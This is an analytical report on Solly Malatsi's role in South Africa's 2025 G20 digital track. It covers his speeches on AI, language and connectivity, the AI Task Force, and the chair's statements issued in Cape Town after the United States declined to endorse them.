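# Solly Malatsi and Artificial Intelligence in South Africa's 2025 G20 Digital Track

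## How the G20's digital work was organised in 2025, and Malatsi's part in it

South Africa was the first African country to chair the G20, a forum of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. It held the post from 1 December 2024 to 30 November 2025. The chair rotates yearly, and the country that holds it proposes the themes, hosts the meetings and drafts the texts. South Africa made artificial intelligence (AI) one of four priorities of the Digital Economy Working Group (DEWG), in which officials prepare the yearly meeting of digital ministers, and the subject of a new, temporary AI Task Force. Solly Malatsi, the Minister of Communications and Digital Technologies, led the ministerial side of both. The ministers met in Cape Town in late September 2025, where South Africa issued the results in its own name after the United States refused to endorse the digital economy text.

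Malatsi, born in 1985, belongs to the Democratic Alliance (DA). He joined the party's staff as a parliamentary researcher in 2008, later worked as spokesperson for the mayor of Cape Town, entered parliament in 2014 and twice served as the DA's national spokesperson. For most of that time the DA was the main opposition to the African National Congress (ANC). After the 2024 election the two parties entered a coalition government under President Cyril Ramaphosa of the ANC, and Malatsi became a minister that July. Mondli Gungubele, the previous minister, stayed on as his deputy. During the G20 year, Malatsi presented a programme whose themes Ramaphosa had announced.

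### How a G20 text comes about

The G20 has no permanent secretariat, and its agreements are political, not legally binding. *G20 and Artificial Intelligence*, by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research organisation, outlines the two tracks of the G20's work. Finance ministers and central bank governors run one. The leaders' personal envoys, called "sherpas", run the other, which includes digital policy.

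Each working group starts from an issue note, a short paper in which the chair sets out the topics it wants to discuss and the outputs it hopes for. Officials from member countries, invited countries and international organisations then meet several times. Between meetings, knowledge partners (outside organisations that the presidency has asked for help) write papers and run workshops. The chair uses this material to draft a ministerial declaration.

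Officials negotiate that draft at their last meeting. *Building camels, not horses* (2025), by Research ICT Africa, a digital policy institute and one of the knowledge partners, describes four days of these negotiations in Cape Town. Delegates went through the draft paragraph by paragraph, and each country tried to insert wording that suited its own politics. They mostly preferred reusing language from earlier presidencies to adopting new ideas. As part of South Africa's preparations, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, helped train the note-takers who edit the text live, according to the South African Government's *South Africa's G20 Digital Economy Working Group* (2025), a report to the ITU's governing council. The ministers take up the officials' text, and the sherpas incorporate the results of all the groups into the declaration that the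 leaders adopt at their summit.

The G20 adopts ministerial declarations by consensus, not by vote, so a single government can prevent one by withholding its endorsement, whether it objects to a phrase or to the whole exercise, and whether or not its officials took part in the drafting. The chair can then publish a chair's statement on its own authority. The wording may be almost the same, but no other government has endorsed it, so none can later be held to its promises. Brazil's G20 note on the working group records an earlier example in the digital track, a chair's summary from Indonesia's presidency in 2022.

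South Africa knew that the need for agreement would limit what it could do. President Cyril Ramaphosa spoke of balancing an ambitious development agenda against the need for "sufficient consensus on key issues" (*Remarks by President Cyril Ramaphosa at the launch of South Africa's G20*, 2024).

### A standing group and a temporary one

The DEWG dates from 2021, according to the G20's *Digital Economy*, a page from Brazil's presidency, and it continues from one chair to the next. For 2025, G20 South Africa's *Digital Economy Working Group* (2025), the issue note, gave it four priorities:

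- connectivity, including the cost of phones and data and the lack of digital skills that keep people offline even where a network exists
- digital public infrastructure (DPI), meaning shared systems such as digital identity, payments and data exchange
- innovation among micro, small and medium enterprises
- "equitable, inclusive and just" AI

AI comes last in that list and first on the presidency's G20 web page for the group, so the order says little about rank.

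At the launch on 3 December 2024, Ramaphosa announced the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation for Sustainable Development (the AI Task Force), one of three task forces. The other two dealt with inclusive growth and food security. In the same speech he promised to create no new working groups or permanent structures, so the AI Task Force would have to do its work within the year.

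The G20 South Africa concept note, the presidency's plan for the whole year, gives the reasons for creating an AI body. Before South Africa's presidency, the G20 had discussed AI mainly in the Digital Economy Working Group (DEWG). Members adopted a set of AI principles under Japan in 2019 and returned to the subject under India in 2023. Under Brazil in 2024, the ministers' declaration included an annex, supported by UNESCO, on the resources that countries need to develop and use AI. South Africa wanted a body that could work across both the Sherpa and Finance tracks, because AI also affected employment, health, trade and finance. It wanted that body to draw attention to the poor access to infrastructure, concentrated market, shortage of skilled people and weak data rules that held developing countries back.

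The presidency asked the Task Force to launch an AI for Africa Initiative, set up a Technology Policy Assistance Facility to help governments write AI strategies and laws, and hold two high-level workshops, one on data governance and the other on ethical uses of AI. The final deliverable was to be a high-level statement combining the other working groups' conclusions about AI. The presidency expected this statement to "commit the G20" to developing and spreading ethical, accessible and resource-efficient AI, although a chair's statement cannot do that.

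By June, Gungubele was describing the coordinating role in stronger terms. In *3rd meeting of G20 task force on AI, data, governance and innovation*, he said the Task Force had become "the nerve centre" for how every G20 working group handled AI. He said it would map where AI mattered most across sectors and keep the wording on AI consistent in all G20 texts, without centralising control. His one concrete example, a hackathon that the tourism working group proposed and his department supported, is weak evidence of coordination. The Task Force had also started slowly. CAIDP's summary of the second meeting shows that members were still discussing its terms of reference in April, more than four months into the presidency.

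The two bodies never divided their work very sharply. The same department chaired both, they usually met in the same week, and both discussed data governance. On AI, roughly, the DEWG handled papers and practical guides, while the Task Force took on the African initiative, the assistance facility and coordination.

### The meetings of 2025

The concept note included a calendar for the year, but several of the dates changed. The first DEWG meeting was planned for 11–13 February 2025, by video conference. It certainly took place before April, since Opp and Massally (2025), in *South Africa sets its ambitious G20 agenda for digital public infrastructure*, mention a national DPI roadmap that South Africa presented at the year's first meetings. The exact days are less certain, because the first Task Force meeting, planned for 13–14 February, was delayed by almost two weeks. It took place online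 on 25 and 26 February, according to CAIDP, and Indiplomacy (2025) confirms the second day.

| Meeting | Planned date | Actual date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| First DEWG | 11–13 February | unconfirmed | online |
| First AI Task Force | 13–14 February | 25–26 February | online |
| Second DEWG and AI Task Force | 8–12 April | 7–11 April | Gqeberha, Eastern Cape |
| Third DEWG and AI Task Force | 10–14 June | June, from about the 9th | Limpopo |
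| Fourth AI Task Force | 17–19 September | unconfirmed | Cape Town |
| Fourth DEWG | 22–24 September | 22–25 September | Cape Town |
| Digital economy ministers | 25–26 September | 29 September | Cape Town |
| AI Task Force ministers | none listed | 30 September | Cape Town |

The South African Government's *Minister Solly Malatsi invites media to the G20 Digital Economy Working Group* (2025) gives the dates of the April meeting and its venue, the Boardwalk convention centre. The June meeting was planned for Hoedspruit, a town in Limpopo. Japan's economy ministry, METI, sent an official to both ministers' meetings and gives their dates in *G20 Digital Economy Ministers' Meeting and AI Task Force Ministers' Meeting Held* (2025). The leaders met in Johannesburg in November, and their declaration of the 22nd welcomed the Task Force's work, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted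 Declaration in South Africa Summit* (2025).

### What the issue note proposed on AI

In the AI section of the issue note, South Africa's G20 presidency argued that developers train algorithms on data sets from which "the vast majority of Africans are excluded". It said that algorithms built on incomplete data cannot be free of bias, so unequal data leads to unequal benefits from AI. The presidency proposed widening access to data and producing more data that is relevant and inclusive.

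The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but the note offers no supporting study or worked case, and the argument shows at most that better data is necessary. The presidency itself named the design of algorithms as a second source of bias, which more data would not fix. The argument also conflicts somewhat with the concept note's warning that the global South could become a site of data extraction, supplying data and cheap digital labour and importing the finished products. Collecting more data about Africans and sharing it more freely could make that worse. The concept note proposed changing the terms of sharing to give communities more control and split the value more fairly, but the presidency did not say how a government would do this.

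South Africa wanted to discuss company safeguards and human rights impact assessments, in which a firm examines whose rights its product might harm and how to prevent that. The model was the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, and South Africa intended the discussion to include social media platforms. It also raised algorithmic transparency, human oversight, and the public's right to know when and how organisations use AI.

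Deepfakes, realistic but false images, video or sound produced with AI, came under information integrity. The presidency was concerned that people who cannot trust what they see online will lose confidence in the digital economy altogether. It suggested international technical standards for authenticating media and detecting fakes, and said these measures would have to remain affordable. It also saw independent journalism and media literacy as part of the answer.

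From all this the presidency drew five deliverables:

- a workshop on AI and inequality
- a toolkit for reducing inequalities connected to the use of AI
- guidelines on access to data for small businesses and researchers, and on data sharing by the public and private sectors
- a workshop on generative AI, deepfakes and information integrity, with possible recommendations
- a review of international experience, to pick out what a country's AI strategy, policy and regulation should contain

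The five outputs did not include human rights impact assessments, and none would have obliged a member to change a law or a company to change a product. They were modest for the scale of the problem described, but South Africa and its partners could produce most of them whether or not the ministers agreed on a declaration.

### Who did the work

Malatsi's name appears in neither the issue note nor the concept note. The foreign ministry, the finance ministry and the Presidency led the overall G20 programme, according to ATNews' *South Africa Launches G20 Presidency, Pledges to Promote Solidarity, Equality and Sustainability*. Malatsi's department shared the Task Force with the foreign and science ministries. Alfred Mashishi, a deputy director-general in the department, chaired the first Task Force meeting. His job already included G20 matters, according to his ICEGOV profile, *Alfred Mashishi*.

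Gungubele appeared at the Task Force more regularly than Malatsi before September. He opened its second meeting with the speech *G20 Task Force on AI, Data, Governance, and Innovation for Sustainable Development* and addressed the third in Limpopo. The programme for the Internet Governance Forum's *Advancing Rights-Respecting AI Governance and Digital Inclusion through G7 and G20* (2025) also listed him to speak for South Africa on AI policy at a session comparing the G7 and the G20.

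Partners did much of the drafting. The South African Government told the ITU council that, by June 2025, UNESCO was working with it on the inequality report and toolkit, and Research ICT Africa and the University of Pretoria had written the paper on access to data. The consultancy BCG supported the connectivity work. In its closing text of 29 September, South Africa thanked eight partners by name: the ITU, UNESCO, the UN Development Programme, the UN's digital and emerging technologies office, Research ICT Africa, the University of Pretoria, University College London and the University of Cambridge. The issue note had also listed the OECD and the UN's industrial development agency as intended partners, but neither is among the eight.

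In *RIA responds to G20 issue statements* (2025), Research ICT Africa described itself as the only partner working on all four priorities and the only one from Africa. The second claim seems to conflict with the list of partners, which includes the University of Pretoria, and with Research ICT Africa's own mention of the African Union and a South African development bank as partners. British and Canadian public funders paid for its work. Its account of the negotiations is valuable because it was present, but it was also defending its own proposals.

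Malatsi opened the joint meetings in Gqeberha on 7 April, the DEWG meeting in June and both ministers' meetings in September. In *Second meeting of the Digital Economy Working Group and Task Force*, from April, he presented the programme as a continuation, tracing the four priorities to Indonesia, India and Brazil and saying that the AI theme of sustainable development and less inequality echoed Brazil's the year before. He had been minister for five months when the presidency began, long enough to have approved or changed his department's plans, and he was politically responsible for them. His personal influence is easier to see in what he emphasised than in how the programme was designed. The issue note mentions that language models for indigenous and local languages "could" help public services. In Gqeberha, Malatsi made the lack of African and other under-represented languages in AI one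 of his main complaints and asked the G20 to act on it.

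## Malatsi's speeches on the benefits and risks of AI

Malatsi gave the opening speech at four G20 digital meetings, but only the one to the AI Task Force ministers on 30 September was mainly about AI. The other three, given in Gqeberha in April, at the DEWG meeting in June and to the digital ministers on 29 September, also covered connectivity, DPI and small businesses. His most developed argument, about language, is in the April speech.

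### The language argument

In *Second meeting of the Digital Economy Working Group*, Malatsi said that the quality of an AI system depends on its data and algorithms, and that both had serious gaps. He spoke at most length about the gap in language. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train most AI models mainly on English and a handful of others. He called this a practical barrier as well as a cultural loss, because it could shut billions of people out of an economy that runs on AI. He urged the G20 to support AI work in low-resource languages, which have too little digital text or speech to train a system well, and to share the data and tools for it. The government's news agency, SAnews, led its report with this request in *SA advocates for linguistic equity in AI at G20* (2025).

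The early steps of Malatsi's argument are hard to dispute. A language model learns from text, so a language with little digital text gives it little to learn from. The step to "billions" is weaker. Thousands of the world's languages have very few speakers, so the share of languages that developers neglect is a poor guide to the share of people. Many speakers of small languages also know a bigger one. Malatsi needed an estimate of how many people speak no language in which AI works well, but he gave none. He also cited no test of how well any model handles languages such as isiZulu or Hausa. His argument does support the narrower claim that someone who has to describe an illness to a chatbot in their second language is at a disadvantage, even if they are not shut out. That would be common in South Africa, which has twelve official languages.

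Malatsi asked members to "support" the work but did not name a sum or a deadline, or say who would own the recordings and texts once countries had shared them. South Africa addressed ownership only in September, when the Task Force's closing text, the G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025), linked access to local-language data with local ownership and fair remuneration.

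He made the same case to audiences at home. TechAfrica News (2025) reported that in an August speech he called for "South African AI for South Africa", trained on local data and aimed at food security, public health and jobs. According to iAfrica, he also praised Google's work on African language models. That praise is in slight tension with his April speech, which listed the concentration of power among AI's possible harms, because Google could close much of the language gap and still control the models.

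In *G20 Summit*, an interview published before the leaders met, Manyane asked Malatsi what an ethical approach to AI would involve. Malatsi said developers should train AI systems "to understand our diverse languages", and the systems should support local innovation and not reinforce existing inequalities. He also listed transparency, fairness and safeguards against bias, but did not say how a regulator would check for any of them.

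### Why he put connectivity first

Malatsi presented AI as the last layer to build, after internet access and digital public infrastructure (DPI). In April he began with internet access. He said that most people who are offline already live within range of a mobile broadband network, but the price of data, the price of a phone or a lack of skills keeps them from using it. He then turned to DPI, which would give people useful services once they were connected. He cited India's digital identity system, Aadhaar, and its payments system, UPI, as examples of shared infrastructure that had brought financial and public services to large numbers of people.

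Malatsi could have connected the layers more closely. People who are offline cannot use a chatbot, and they write and record almost nothing that developers could use to train one. Getting speakers of a small language online would therefore also ease the shortage of training data, though slowly.

Malatsi's June speech was mostly about connectivity. Research ICT Africa's *Minister Malatsi sets bold digital agenda at G20 Working Group meeting*, which TechAfrica News first published on 9 June, quotes him at length. He claimed that governments concentrate on networks and neglect the reasons people do not use them, such as income, handset prices and whether online services are relevant to their lives. "We cannot address what we do not measure," he said, and South Africa was paying for better statistics so that other members could design policies around demand as well as supply. He told the delegates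 about NOVAR, a free e-learning platform that two entrepreneurs from Gumbani Village had built without formal training.

Malatsi spoke only briefly about AI in June. He acknowledged its power to transform, warned that it could reinforce inequality, and called for systems that reflect African languages and realities. He also raised generative AI and deepfakes. He closed by asking members to keep in mind "the lived experiences of millions who remain excluded from digital opportunity". This request to governments was much vaguer than the one he had made about languages two months earlier.

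People need internet access to benefit from AI tools they use themselves, such as a tutoring app or an online clinic booking, but access matters less for systems that institutions run. Malatsi's best example of a benefit, in the August speech, was the South African Revenue Service's use of AI to detect fraud and stop illicit tax refunds, which he said protects billions in public money. A pensioner who has never been online gains from that as much as anyone. A bank or police force can also harm someone who does not own a phone by applying a biased algorithm to them. Connecting people does not protect them from such uses, so the connectivity programme could not replace rules on how institutions use AI.

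### The two September speeches

By 29 September, Malatsi was mostly reporting on finished work. In *Opening address G20 Digital Economy Working Group*, he said that AI "holds immense promise" for productivity, public services and development, and that clear principles and sound governance had to guide it. He wanted AI to be safe, transparent and consistent with human rights. The closest he came to discussing job losses in the speech was saying that AI "must serve people, not replace them", and he proposed no measures to achieve this.

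In April Malatsi had urged the G20 to act on language, but in September he said that "we" had encouraged investment in local language models and open-source tools, and had emphasised training and expertise in developing countries. He now asked the ministers to carry the year's work forward and turn commitments into action. He also spoke of the frameworks "we have agreed upon", although South Africa issued that day's results in its own name.

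The next day, Tuesday 30 September, Malatsi opened the AI Task Force meeting. He called AI "a profound transformative force" and said the Task Force was one of the cornerstones of the G20 presidency. iAfrica placed the speech on a Monday, but the Task Force's closing text and the Department of Communications & Digital Technologies' notice, *Minister Malatsi Opens G20 AI Task Force* (2025), both carry the 30 September date.

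In September, Malatsi said AI platforms were making health systems more efficient, farming more resilient and education easier to reach, and were helping governments deliver services, as quoted in Harmse's *G20 Task Force Three*. He also mentioned creativity, better decisions and progress on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. In April he had asked how AI could improve healthcare, education, agriculture and governance; by September he was describing improvements in largely the same fields as already happening. Neither the April speech nor the passages Harmse quoted names a system or gives a measured result, so the tax example from August remains his most concrete evidence that AI works for the public.

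Without strong oversight, he told the Task Force, AI could "deepen inequality, amplify bias and erode trust". He had used almost the same words in August, when he warned that it could "automate bias, reinforce inequality, and erode trust". His answer was international cooperation and a list of priorities, which iAfrica gives in this order:

- data governance
- AI in public services
- research collaboration through open data and shared infrastructure
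- deepfakes, misinformation and digital literacy
- the representation of many languages and cultures in AI
- the AI for Africa Initiative

The thematic headings of the G20 text from the same day cover the same subjects in the same order. Malatsi seems to have been introducing a document that officials had already drafted, so language's drop to fifth place is poor evidence that he personally cared less about it than in April.

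### The figures for people offline and the GSMA's $3.5 trillion

In April Malatsi said, citing the ITU, that roughly 2.9 billion people had no internet access. On 30 September, according to iAfrica, he again put the number at nearly 2.9 billion. But in the statement from the meeting he had opened the day before, G20 South Africa gave a figure of about 2.6 billion, or 30% of the world's population, without citing a source.

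Both numbers match ITU estimates. The agency put the number of people offline at 2.9 billion for 2021 and, in its report for 2024, at 2.6 billion. Malatsi's figure of 2.9 billion was therefore more than three years old when he first used it at the G20. He may have taken it from the presidency's concept note for the Task Force, which also has "nearly 2,9 billion", as Harmse reported. In November 2025, after the Cape Town meetings, the ITU published a new estimate of 2.2 billion. It also revised its 2024 figure down to 2.3 billion, so most of the apparent drop from 2.6 billion came from better data rather than from people going online.

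The error does not weaken his argument much, since even 2.2 billion people is about a quarter of humanity. But it hides several years of progress, and it is surprising because he had told the June meeting how much measurement mattered.

Malatsi also said that the world economy could gain "a staggering $3.5 trillion" by 2030 if everyone now offline started using the internet, and that developing countries would receive 90% of the benefit. The estimate comes from a 2024 report on mobile internet connectivity by the GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, but it is the total extra output over the years 2023 to 2030. Spread over eight years, it comes to about $440 billion a year, less than half of one percent of world output. The gain would be proportionally larger for the poorer countries that would receive most of it.

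The GSMA's estimate covers mobile internet use in general, so it is not evidence for what AI would add. The GSMA's members also sell the connections whose value it was estimating. Malatsi's two figures describe different populations, because the GSMA counts people who do not use mobile internet, while the ITU counts people who are offline.

### The fund he mentioned in April

In the part of his Gqeberha speech about small businesses, before he reached AI, Malatsi said that members "must also consider the idea of an innovation fund or facility" for digital entrepreneurs in underserved regions. He added that people had suggested this together with "a possible global fund for AI and digital innovation". He did not say who had suggested it, how large either fund might be or which governments would contribute.

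Some press reports described the proposal for an innovation fund in stronger terms than the government's published text of Malatsi's speech. According to ITWeb Africa's *Ahead of G20 Summit, SA pushes for an innovation fund*, South Africa had "called for" the fund and Malatsi had "made the plea" for it. Its quotations differ from the published text in several places, so he may have departed from his script. But SAnews, reporting on the same day, used the softer wording, in which members only "consider" the idea.

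Malatsi did not mention the global fund in his speech of 29 September, though he spoke of combining public and private money to pay for connectivity and of studies on how to build an African venture capital network. iAfrica's account of his speech the next day also doesn't mention the fund, but reports that he wanted investment in line with Agenda 2063, the African Union's long-term development plan. The language work he had asked for in April needed funding to collect speech and text that companies had little commercial reason to collect. The global fund or the AI for Africa Initiative might have paid for this. He said the initiative would pool support from G20 members, international organisations and African institutions and create datasets ready for AI. He did not say how much of the fund or the initiative's support would go to languages.

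### The risks he named and the ones he left out

Malatsi was most specific about harm in April, when he named bias, misinformation and the concentration of power. He said algorithms had already shown racial or gender bias in hiring, lending and policing. "These are systemic harms we have to root out," he said. He asked G20 members to share what they had learned about regulation and about standards for safety and trustworthiness.

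Malatsi introduced bias as a problem "beyond language", and it needs a different remedy. A speech system fails speakers of a small language because it was trained on too little of their speech. A policing system can go wrong because it has too many records of one group, whose members officers stopped more often in the past. More data of the same kind would worsen the bias. An authority would have to test the system's decisions and be able to stop its use. Malatsi did not propose requiring any G20 country to do this.

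The AI risks Malatsi named changed over the year. He added deepfakes at the June meeting, and by 29 September he was speaking of generative AI, misinformation and harmful content. In that speech he no longer mentioned concentration of power or gave examples from hiring, lending and policing. Against misinformation he mainly offered digital literacy, which leaves much of the work to users. He later criticised that approach in *Government Social Media Summit*, a July 2026 speech, warning against placing "the full burden of safety on users" when companies design their systems to maximise attention.

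Malatsi did not discuss the loss of human control over advanced AI systems, or large-scale misuse such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons, in his April or 29 September speeches. The press accounts of his June and 30 September speeches do not mention these subjects either. He did use the word "safe", and in April he urged countries to invest in cybersecurity as they moved vital services online, but he did not connect that with AI. In an undated radio interview, he spoke of a determination to ensure that AI "is not manipulated to infringe on basic human rights", according to The Citizen's *AI could be a game changer for South Africa, says Malatsi*. That could cover some forms of misuse. He did not argue against the larger dangers, so their absence from his remarks does not show that he thinks they are unreal.

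The Task Force's concept note, as Harmse summarised it, also lists breaches of privacy, labour exploitation and environmental damage. Malatsi raised data protection in connection with DPI, but in April and in the two September speeches he said little or nothing about labour exploitation or environmental damage as risks of AI. He therefore passed over some present harms as well as future ones. The harms he chose mostly fitted an argument about inclusion.

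He also said little about the risk of AI getting things wrong, which later caused him trouble. In the interview before the leaders' summit, he had said that the government was finalising a national AI policy. Schutters (2026) reported in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* that Malatsi later had to withdraw a draft of the policy after someone used AI in drafting it, and that in September 2026 he promised a new one by March 2027. "Hallucination" is the usual term for false material that an AI system presents as fact.

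There is still a good case for his emphasis. The harms he named were already affecting people. Companies have little reason to build good tools for languages whose speakers are few or poor, so it is sensible to spend public money on them. South Africa was also speaking for countries that wanted these subjects on the agenda. The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, told the 30 September meeting that the Task Force had addressed "key priorities championed by developing country G20 members", and it backed the equal participation of all nations in shaping AI. This is evidence of support for the agenda, but it does not show that the priorities were right.

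Malatsi had reasons to raise the risks of the most capable AI systems at the G20. Its members include the United States and China, whose companies build those systems, and few other forums let a developing country question both governments about what the systems might do. Large-scale misuse would also harm countries with weak cyber defences, and the wider access to AI that Malatsi wanted gives more people the means to misuse it. He could reasonably have answered that a G20 text binds nobody and that the United States would not endorse even a mild one. That is a reason to expect little from raising the subject, but he could easily have given it a paragraph in one of his four speeches.

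## The Cape Town ministers' meetings and their two statements

A week before the G20's digital ministers met in Cape Town, the United States told the other members that it did not want a ministerial declaration. Research ICT Africa, which gives the fullest account, reports that no American delegate was in the room when officials began their final round of negotiations on 22 September. The US instead objected by video to substantial parts of the draft and said that negotiating it line by line would be of little value. It recommended that South Africa issue the text in its own name, as a chair's statement.

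The other delegations continued for four days, and by the end everyone present had accepted a text. At the ministers' meeting on 29 September, the US representative refused to endorse it, which Research ICT Africa describes as effectively a veto. South Africa then published the text as a chair's statement, as the US had suggested a week earlier.

Negotiations probably began before September. *Digital Cooperation for Inclusive Development* (Digital Watch, 2025) transcribes a conference session on 11 July in which the Brazilian diplomat Marcelo Martinez mentioned a three-day DEWG negotiating meeting due to start the next Monday. Martinez, who had worked on Brazil's 2024 presidency, said that only one of its 11 digital documents was a G20 product, and took this as a sign of how hard it is to reach consensus in the group.

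### How good the evidence is

Research ICT Africa had a stake in the outcome, and Malatsi, the Japanese government and the South Centre do not mention an American refusal in their accounts of the meetings.

The statement that G20 South Africa published on 29 September supports part of the story. Declarations use "we", and South Africa changed this to "the meeting" almost throughout but missed several places. It also left a drafting note marked "EU" in the list of annexes. The note is about a mismatch with paragraph 39, although the published paragraphs have no numbers. Other members had clearly been working on the draft, but these leftovers do not show who refused it.

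Research ICT Africa is not consistent about who was to blame. *A networked approach to capacity building* names the United States, but the organisation's response to the G20 issue statements blames unnamed "key G20 Member States" for a "collapsed compromise". Both versions could be true if several governments weakened the text and one then rejected it. Each post also contains a small error. The first calls the failed declaration a "binding" commitment, but G20 declarations are not binding. The second complains that the G20 had "again" failed to agree, though its digital ministers had adopted a declaration the year before.

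Its quotation from the statement's closing thanks also seems to come from a draft, since it lists eight partner organisations and the published text lists fifteen, including the OECD, the World Bank and the South Centre.

The AI Task Force's ministers met on 30 September, and the meeting also ended in a chair's statement. Research ICT Africa's account of the negotiations does not cover this statement, so the reason it was not a declaration is less certain. The South Centre already called it "the Chair's Statement" in its speech to the meeting, which suggests that South Africa had given up on a declaration before the discussion ended.

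### The American case against global AI governance

Research ICT Africa does not report which passages the US disliked or why, but American officials explained their general policy that year. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave the fullest explanation to the UN Security Council on 24 September, the third day of the Cape Town talks. He said the US rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025).

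According to the United Nations transcript, Kratsios argued that broad overregulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He wanted to rely on free citizens and cooperation between independent nations, and he said that "ideological fixations" on social equity, climate and existential risk were dangers to progress. He also said the US would export complete packages of AI technology so that allies and trade partners could build "sovereign" AI systems on American foundations.

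In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration accused the UN, the OECD and the G7 of advocating burdensome regulation and of promoting cultural agendas at odds with American values or shaped by Chinese companies, according to Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025). The Atlantic Council notes that the plan also lists the G20 among the bodies where the US should counter its adversaries' influence.

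There is a serious argument that an international body with real power over AI would give authoritarian governments a say in how people elsewhere use it. Detailed rules also cost small companies proportionally more than large ones, so they can strengthen the few firms whose dominance worries developing countries. Kratsios did not discuss non-binding texts, but the US could add that these matter too, because once a government lets a phrase through, negotiators are likely to reuse it the next year as settled language.

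However, the argument fits the Cape Town text poorly. South Africa proposed no regulator or binding rule, and the Task Force statement affirms each country's right to regulate AI for itself. Much of the wording came from the declaration that the G20 (2024) adopted in Maceió, Brazil, while Joe Biden was US president. South Africa also welcomed a UN resolution on safe AI that the US had proposed in 2024.

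Some passages do conflict with the policy Kratsios described. In the September text, South Africa stressed the importance of "global AI governance" with meaningful participation by developing countries, while the Maceió declaration refers more loosely to international cooperation. South Africa also tied AI to equality and the Sustainable Development Goals, and encouraged efforts to reduce its environmental impact. An American official who took the policy literally would have had reason to object to all of these passages.

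The US may also have been objecting to South Africa's presidency as a whole. allAfrica's *World Backs South Africa As G20 Deal Passes Without the Usa* (2025) reported that it stayed away from the leaders' summit in November and warned that it would block any deal presented as a consensus. Its policy on AI outlasted the dispute. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that Kratsios repeated in New Delhi the following February that the US "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

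### AI in the two statements

The 29 September statement covers all four of the DEWG's priorities. The 30 September statement is shorter, deals only with AI and data, and includes the earlier statement as an annex. Both contain many qualifications, such as "voluntary" and "consistent with applicable legal frameworks", which let each government decide how much, if anything, to do.

Both statements endorse "risk-based" AI policy, which usually means that rules become stricter as the possible harm increases. For example, a system that decides who gets a loan would face more checks than one that recommends films. Neither specifies which uses are high-risk or what checks they need. On 30 September the G20 meeting also affirmed that jurisdictions "are entitled to develop, adopt and regulate AI", which governments can cite in support of either strict rules or hardly any.

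The commitments on bias are more substantial. The 29 September statement "committed to address algorithmic bias" and supported the development of evaluation frameworks and auditing tools that test how AI systems perform in real use, throughout their life. Such audits are needed to detect the kinds of bias in hiring, lending and policing that Malatsi gave as examples in April. They can find harm that a developer missed because its test data had the same gaps as its training data. But the statement does not specify who would carry out the audits, whether companies would have to give auditors access, or what would happen if a system failed.

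The first statement encouraged open-source models and the development of local-language ones. Open-source models make local-language ones easier to build, because a university or small company can adapt a published model to isiXhosa, for example, using much less text than it would need to train its own, and avoid most of the cost of training. The statement calls for open models to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", but doesn't address how to achieve this when a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

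The statements list many harms from deepfakes, including fraud, identity theft and non-consensual explicit images, but the response they describe is weaker. Members attended a workshop, "considered" better detection and reflected on how AI applications and social media platforms might watermark and label synthetic content. Neither statement takes up the technical standards against deepfakes that South Africa had suggested in the G20 issue note *Digital Economy Working Group (DEWG)*. The statements also differ on who attended the workshop, with "the G20 members" in the first and only "some G20 members" in the second.

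### Digital infrastructure and data

South Africa kept the definition of digital public infrastructure loose. The 29 September statement describes it as integrated digital systems that should be secure and able to work together, and that "can be" built on open standards. It adds that the concept is still evolving and that countries may use other names for it. This let governments with very different systems accept the same paragraph. The statement is firmer on digital identity, calling respect for human rights, including privacy, a foundational requirement.

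The data passages are meant to satisfy two groups of countries. For Japan and others that want information to cross borders easily, both statements support "data free flow with trust", the principle that data should move freely where privacy and security are protected. Members had endorsed the phrase in Maceió in connection with data sharing by governments, and in Cape Town they applied it directly to developing and deploying AI.

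Some countries fear supplying data as raw material to foreign companies. On this concern, the Task Force statement calls for respect for local ownership and "fair remuneration" when people provide access to data in indigenous and local languages. It calls for similar protection of the cultural heritage and traditional knowledge of Indigenous peoples and local communities. An annex adds that data governance is key to consent and compensation for rights holders. It also reports that participants encouraged technology companies to contribute to national AI programmes where they "extract data value".

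These aims can conflict. Suppose a foreign company wants recordings of folk tales to train a speech system. Removing the speakers' names may deal with privacy, and the recordings could then leave the country under data free flow with trust. But fair payment also requires that somebody be able to refuse access until the company agrees to terms. Somebody must also decide whom to pay, since the speaker, the archive that made the recording and the community whose tale it is could all have a claim. South Africa put both principles in its text but gave no rule for choosing between them.

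### What changed on the way to the final text

Research ICT Africa complained that the negotiators had diluted the draft, but did not quote the removed wording. Readers can partly check this complaint against earlier documents.

| Subject | Maceió declaration, 2024 | Issue note for 2025 | Malatsi, April 2025 | Final statements, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main description of AI | safe, secure and trustworthy | equitable, inclusive and just | ethical and inclusive | equitable, inclusive, trustworthy and sustainable |
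| Human rights impact assessments | absent | a topic for discussion | absent | absent |
| Data justice | absent | raised for both DPI and AI | absent | absent |
| Concentration of power | absent | absent | named as a possible harm | absent |
| New fund | absent | absent | an innovation fund to "consider", and a possible global fund for AI | "innovation funds" as one way to finance inclusion; no global fund |
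| AI in local languages | absent | a possible tool for public services | his main request on AI | encouraged, with fair payment for data |
| Audits | for AI that handles online information | general oversight of algorithms | sharing of regulatory practice | tools to audit AI systems in general |

The UK government's copy of the Maceió declaration skips paragraph 20, so the absences in that column are a little less certain than the others.

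The name of the AI priority lost "just" but kept "equitable" and "inclusive", so the change matters less than it may seem. "Trustworthy" was also safer wording, since members had already accepted it in Maceió. But the idea of data justice was dropped too. South Africa's issue note used that term to mean correcting the harms of data-driven technology and sharing out the opportunities, such as procurement contracts and research work. The final texts cover some of this through representative datasets and fair payment, but they do not discuss who gets the contracts.

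The clearest loss is human rights impact assessments, which would have given companies a specific job to do and provided a method for checking. The 29 September statement still mentions human rights more than a dozen times, and in one place its wording is slightly stronger than in 2024. The Maceió ministers wanted AI policy to be consistent with "applicable legal frameworks" on human rights and other matters. The Cape Town ministers called for consistency with human rights themselves, which is a higher standard in a country whose laws protect them badly.

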